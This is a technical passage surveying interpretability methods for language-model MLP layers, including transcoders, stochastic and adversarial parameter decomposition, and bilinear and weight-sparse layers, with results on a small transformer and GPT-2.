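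The Gemma Scope transcoder separated the meanings less well. Its latents in this graph were related to the same three neurons, and one responded to both "red" and "transparent", as neuron 5039 does. So whether a transcoder resolves this kind of polysemanticity depends on how researchers train it.

It is also uncertain whether the model treats "red" as a separate feature at this point. Removing neurons 5039 and 7405 showed that together they help produce the answer, so later layers use their combined output. But the two "red" latents are active at the same time and might be overlapping parts of a continuous range of related meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the case as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity by recombining neurons.

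## Decomposing the layer's weights

A list of an MLP's neurons, with their read and write vectors, is already a complete decomposition of its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) rejects this decomposition because it is needlessly long and its parts are polysemantic. The paper's alternative, parameter decomposition, looks for parts that avoid both problems but still add up to the real weights, which is the main advantage of the neuron list. It splits the weight matrices themselves, whereas an SAE splits the vectors that pass through a layer and a transcoder replaces the layer.

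### Rank-one pieces

The simplest part of a matrix is a rank-one piece, uvᵀ. It takes a reading of its input along v and writes the result along u:

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x) u

Any matrix is a sum of such pieces, in infinitely many ways:

W = u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

The aim is to write the layer's weights as a sum of pieces so that, on any one input, the model needs only a few of them and we can remove any combination of the others without changing the output.

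The number of pieces can be larger than the rank of the matrix. The toy model that stores five features as a pentagon has a weight matrix with two rows and five columns, so its rank is 2, but its natural pieces are the five columns, one per feature. When only the third feature is active, the other four pieces are multiplied by zero, so removing any of them doesn't change the stored vector. If the matrix were split into only two pieces, at least three of the five features would need both. Braun and colleagues' method recovered one piece per feature from a toy model of this kind.

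### From attributions to random masks

In that first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each part is a full set of weights for the whole model rather than a rank-one piece, because a mechanism may involve neurons in several layers. For example, if a model has stored the fact that the sky is blue, the method searches for a single direction in the space of all the model's weights that encodes this fact.

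For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It keeps the parts with the largest effects, runs the model with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Two further losses make all the parts add up to the original weights and keep the rank of each part low.

The method found the expected parts in three kinds of toy network. One was the compressed-computation network, with 50 neurons and 100 ReLU functions, which the method split into one part per function. But Bhagat and colleagues later traced that network's apparent advantage to a side effect of its design, which weakens this result as evidence that the method can separate functions computed in superposition.

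With the first method, splitting a model into a thousand parts takes a thousand times as much memory as the model itself. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called that method impractical because it needs too much compute and is too sensitive to training settings. Their version splits each matrix separately into rank-one pieces. A trained network predicts how important each piece is on each input, and the method tests these predictions by randomly and partially removing the less important pieces.

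In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied this version to GPT-2 small, using two sentences about which sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. They found 96 active pieces. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on other facts. The model still named Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the pieces seem to store the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

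Two sentences leave the method a lot of freedom, however. Christensen and Smith point out that training can write new computation into pieces that neither sentence uses, in which case the result would no longer describe GPT-2. They reduced this risk by replacing only some of the matrices at a time.

### The five losses of the adversarial method

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced most of this trust in random removals with an adversary. As before, a network assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask

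m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is any number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays in place. A piece with an importance of 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, so the model has to work whether that piece is present, absent or partly present. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

The parameter-faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between each original matrix and the sum of its pieces. Any remaining difference becomes an extra piece with its importance fixed at 0, so the model should also work without it.

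The importance loss is the sum of g^p over all pieces and tokens, and it encourages using few pieces. Training starts at p = 2, which makes optimisation easier, and gradually lowers p to 0.4. At p = 2, two pieces with an importance of 0.5 add 0.5 to the loss, while one piece with an importance of 1 adds 1. At p = 0.4, the two pieces add 1.52, so using one piece gives a lower loss.

The stochastic reconstruction loss draws each r at random and measures the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's. Random draws test typical removals but can miss rare, damaging ones.

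The adversarial reconstruction loss is the same divergence, but with values of r chosen by gradient ascent to make it as large as possible. Suppose piece A adds 3 to some output and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed them together could mark both as unimportant. Adversarial values of r would remove only one, which changes the output, so training has to mark both as important. The loss also rules out a decomposition that has a separate set of weights for each training text and marks only that text's set as important. Such a lookup table would reproduce every output without describing the model, but it fails when adversarial values of r switch on the sets for other texts.

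The test would be too strict if the adversary could choose r freely for each text. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits in superposition each add noise of 0.001 with a random sign. The noise typically adds up to about 0.1, but an adversary that removed only the negative contributions would raise it to about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. The adversary can still exploit systematic flaws, but it can't easily exploit the noise on a single text.

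The frequency loss multiplies a piece's importance penalty by log₂(1 + n), where n is roughly the number of tokens in the batch that need the piece. One piece needed by 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of about 9,970, while two pieces needed by 500 tokens each get a combined penalty of about 8,970. Without this loss, training would not penalize a piece for doing several unrelated jobs.

### Sixty-four circuits in 21 neurons

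A rank-one piece can do more than one thing, as a construction in Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) shows. The construction packs many small circuits into one network, on the condition that exactly one is active at a time. Gibson divides the neurons into blocks and gives each circuit a pair of blocks, i and j.

The input starts in block i, next to a code that identifies the pair (i, j). In the following layer, the code gives every block except j a large negative bias, so their ReLUs output zero and cause no interference. The weights from block i to block j carry out the circuit's first step, the weights from j back to i carry out the next, and so on. Every pair has its own weights, so the number of circuits can grow with the square of the number of blocks.

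In the case Bushnaq and colleagues consider, 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers of 21 neurons, and groups of eight circuits share a starting or a target neuron. Suppose eight circuits start at neuron i and lead to eight different neurons, with weights w_1 to w_8. If e_j is the vector with a 1 at neuron j and 0 elsewhere, their matrices add up to

w_1e_1e_iᵀ + … + w_8e_8e_iᵀ = (w_1e_1 + … + w_8e_8)e_iᵀ

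The right-hand side is again a rank-one matrix, so a single piece can hold all eight circuits. The importance loss does not favor splitting it, because each input needs one piece either way, but the frequency loss does. If 6,400 tokens use the 64 circuits equally often, the frequency loss is 31% lower with 64 separate pieces than with eight merged ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the reading along v was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They chose the frequency loss largely by trial and error and don't claim that it catches every kind of merging.

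### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Each MLP has 3,072 GELU neurons and reads from a 768-dimensional stream. They split all 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. At the end of training, 9,972 of these were still live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. A token needs 205 pieces on average, about 2% of the live ones.

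The model's loss depends on which pieces stay in place:

| Pieces in place | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

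The last column shows the share of the original model's training compute at which it had the same loss. Because the loss hardly changes near the end of training, an increase of just 0.01 there lowers this share by 18 percentage points. Even so, a model with only the pieces judged necessary is about as good as the original was after a tenth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for an SAE with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though they warn that differences in how the two models were trained could distort the comparison.

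Random masks do better than keeping only the important pieces because training uses random masks and never tests the important pieces alone. The researchers left that test out because a decomposition can be trained to pass it without capturing more of the model's computation.

The adversary shows that the importance values are far from exact. Its masks produced a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so at 160 steps the masked model was confidently wrong. The adversary did this using only pieces that were supposed to be wholly or partly unnecessary. Some of the failure may come from harmless noise, as in the example of the 10,000 circuits. Nobody knows how robust a faithful decomposition should be.

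The decomposition also depends on a separate eight-layer transformer, which computes the importance values from the model's activations across the whole text, including later tokens. Based on its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, nearly 20 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. The importance values show which pieces are needed for a token, but the decomposition doesn't explain the rule the transformer uses to select them.

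The method also takes a lot of compute. By a rough estimate (parameters times training tokens), training the importance network alone took twice as much compute as training the language model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, say that decomposing large models in full would take vast compute. They propose recovering only the pieces that process chosen inputs and putting everything else into one high-rank remainder. From a four-block transformer, they extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the language used to style web pages.

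### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared replacing all four MLPs with their decomposition to replacing them with transcoders. Under the usual training objectives, the decomposition raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. But the decomposition is trained on the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained on each layer's output.

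When the transcoders also trained on the final predictions, the clear advantage disappeared. The results then depended on whether each transcoder received the layer's exact input or an input that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that write to a single layer:

| | Tested on exact inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
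| Transcoders trained on exact inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Weight decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders outperform the decomposition when the test matches their training, but they fail badly on other tests. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating the MLPs. This is probably right, but the comparison slightly favors the decomposition, because its random and adversarial masks expose it to many kinds of error during training.

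The pieces were about as readable as the latents of ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. The decomposition also seems to avoid splitting broad features into ever narrower ones. The largest decomposition had eight times as many pieces available as the smallest, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their latents.

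A second test of splitting is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of pieces in the corresponding decompositions. But pieces from different decompositions resemble one another less in general, so few could have had several matches. Across random seeds, the average cosine between a piece's vector and its closest counterpart was 0.48 for write vectors and 0.52 for read vectors. The figure for ordinary transcoders was 0.81, although it fell to 0.44 when they were trained on the final predictions. If the model has one correct set of mechanisms, the method doesn't yet find it reliably. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may instead be many equally faithful sets.

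### Six pieces or 150

The adversary also changes which circuits look complete. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction and found six that were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. Four of them carry information about "princess" forward, starting with two in the first MLP. The other two are in the third MLP, where they respond to "lost" and promote a pronoun. The same six pieces also worked for "The lady lost".

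But when the adversary could restore some of the missing pieces, the probability of "her" dropped below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 0.443. The small circuit is enough to produce the word, but it leaves out the pieces that suppress competing predictions. It also gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is a sign of the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on most earlier methods of finding circuits, which don't use an adversary.

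The circuits also show that the pieces themselves can be polysemantic. One of the two pieces in the first MLP is active on female names and text about women, but also in various other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

### Editing a piece by hand

Because the pieces add up to the real weights, a researcher can edit one piece and put it back into the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to turn every emoticon into a surprised face by making the model predict "o" after any ":" that started an emoticon. Changing the token ":" itself would have affected ordinary colons too.

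They found six pieces in the third MLP's output matrix that were active on the first characters of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. Replacing one piece's write vector with a multiple of the direction for "o" raised the probability of "o" after these characters and had limited effects on other text. The multiple had to be negative because the piece's reading is negative on emoticons.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on ten examples did better on the text around emoticons but worse elsewhere. The manual edit needed no training examples, although finding the piece required decomposing the whole model. They call the task cherry-picked, since they chose it because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons.

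### The neurons between the pieces

Parameter decomposition gets closer to the middle of the MLP than SAEs do, because its pieces are parts of W_in and W_out. But it splits the two matrices separately, and the neurons lie between them. Let u_c and v_c be the write and read vectors of piece c in W_in. Its write vector has one entry for each neuron. A piece k in W_out has a read vector q_k, also with one entry per neuron, and its reading is

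s_k = Σ_i q_ki σ(Σ_c u_ci (v_c · x) + b_i)

Both sums are linear, so all conditional behavior still comes from σ. For the neuron that computes an AND, with activation ReLU(a + b − 1), one piece could supply a and another b. The decomposition would identify both pieces, but it would not describe the rule that neither alone is enough to activate the neuron.

The arrows in the paper's circuits don't describe such rules either. Each arrow's strength is a piece's reading and importance multiplied by a gradient, which measures the piece's influence on one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish attribution graphs, the only kind they have built, from computational graphs, which would be enough to calculate the output.

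They hope that the missing rules are simple. If a layer both looks up where the Eiffel Tower is and adds months, any interaction between the two circuits at the neurons would tend to cause errors, so training has a reason to keep them apart. To check this, they estimated how strongly each piece c' of W_in interferes with each piece c:

I(c, c') = (Σ_i |u_ci| |u_c'i| / Σ_i u_ci²) × (Σ_t |a_tc| |a_tc'| / Σ_t a_tc²)

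Here a_tc is the reading of piece c at token t, weighted by importance. The first factor is large if both pieces write strongly to the same neurons, and the second is large if both are strongly active on the same tokens. A piece's interaction with itself is always 1. The measure isn't symmetric, because a strong piece can determine whether a neuron is active while a weak one barely affects it.

In the first MLP, most values were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones involved either pairs of pieces that often work together or a few pieces that interact with nearly all the others. The second MLP had many more large values, and the researchers suspect their decomposition of that layer is faulty.

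However, small values do not show that a layer's nonlinear computation is simple. In Hänni and colleagues' construction with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, each feature connects to about 500 neurons, and any two features share about 25. If each feature has its own piece, the first factor for two features is 25/500, or 0.05. If the second feature is active on 1% of the tokens where the first is, the interaction is only 0.0005. Yet the layer uses those 25 shared neurons to compute the AND of the two features. It computes 499,500 such ANDs, one for each pair of features, but a matrix of these interaction values would look almost empty.

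The measure also ignores whether the interaction affects the output and how close a neuron is to its threshold, where a small contribution can matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and the investigation very preliminary.

Circuits that are active all the time pose a different difficulty. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader worried that the most important circuits, such as those behind deceptive behaviour, might be active on too many tokens for a method that relies on sparsity. One of the researchers replied that the method can find constantly active pieces, and had found two that make the model attend to the previous token. But it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them.

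### Bilinear layers and sparse weights

Another option is to train models whose nonlinear steps are easier to describe. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without σ. Each neuron simply multiplies its two readings, so the layer's output along any direction e is

e · y = Σ_n (e · w_n)(w_gate,n · x)(w_up,n · x) = xᵀBx

where B is a fixed symmetric matrix that we can calculate from the weights. If the stream contains features j and k with strengths f_j and f_k along directions d_j and d_k, the pair contributes

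2 f_j f_k (d_jᵀBd_k)

The number in brackets is the same on every input because the layer has no thresholds and no slopes that change as neurons switch on or off. If "Dallas" and "a question about a US state" together promote "Texas", a single coefficient gives the strength of that interaction. Each combination of a gate piece, an up piece and an output piece of the weights also has one fixed coefficient. Parameter decomposition lacks such fixed coefficients for ordinary MLPs.

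The loss in performance seems to be small. In Shazeer's comparison of gated layers, a bilinear layer reached a log-perplexity of 1.648, which is about 70% of the way from ReLU to SwiGLU. The larger problem is the number of coefficients. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs for each output direction, and superposition gives most of them a nonzero coefficient whether or not the model uses them. The description is exact, but it isn't short unless we can also find a sparse set of features or pieces. This approach also requires training a new model, since existing SwiGLU layers include σ.

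Weight-sparse transformers keep the usual nonlinearity but are trained with nearly all weights fixed at zero. A neuron with 768 inputs is hard to describe, but if it has only four, each either on or off, we can list all 16 cases. Sparse weights also make the model less likely to spread a function over many neurons, since each extra neuron uses some of the few connections available.

Sparse weights require more computing power because graphics processors normally take as long to multiply zeros as any other numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a matrix needs 1,000 times as many entries to hold as many useful weights as a dense one, and roughly 1,000 times as much computing unless special software can skip the zeros. Explanations of sparse models also still need testing, since the misleading circuits in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* came from models of this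 kind.
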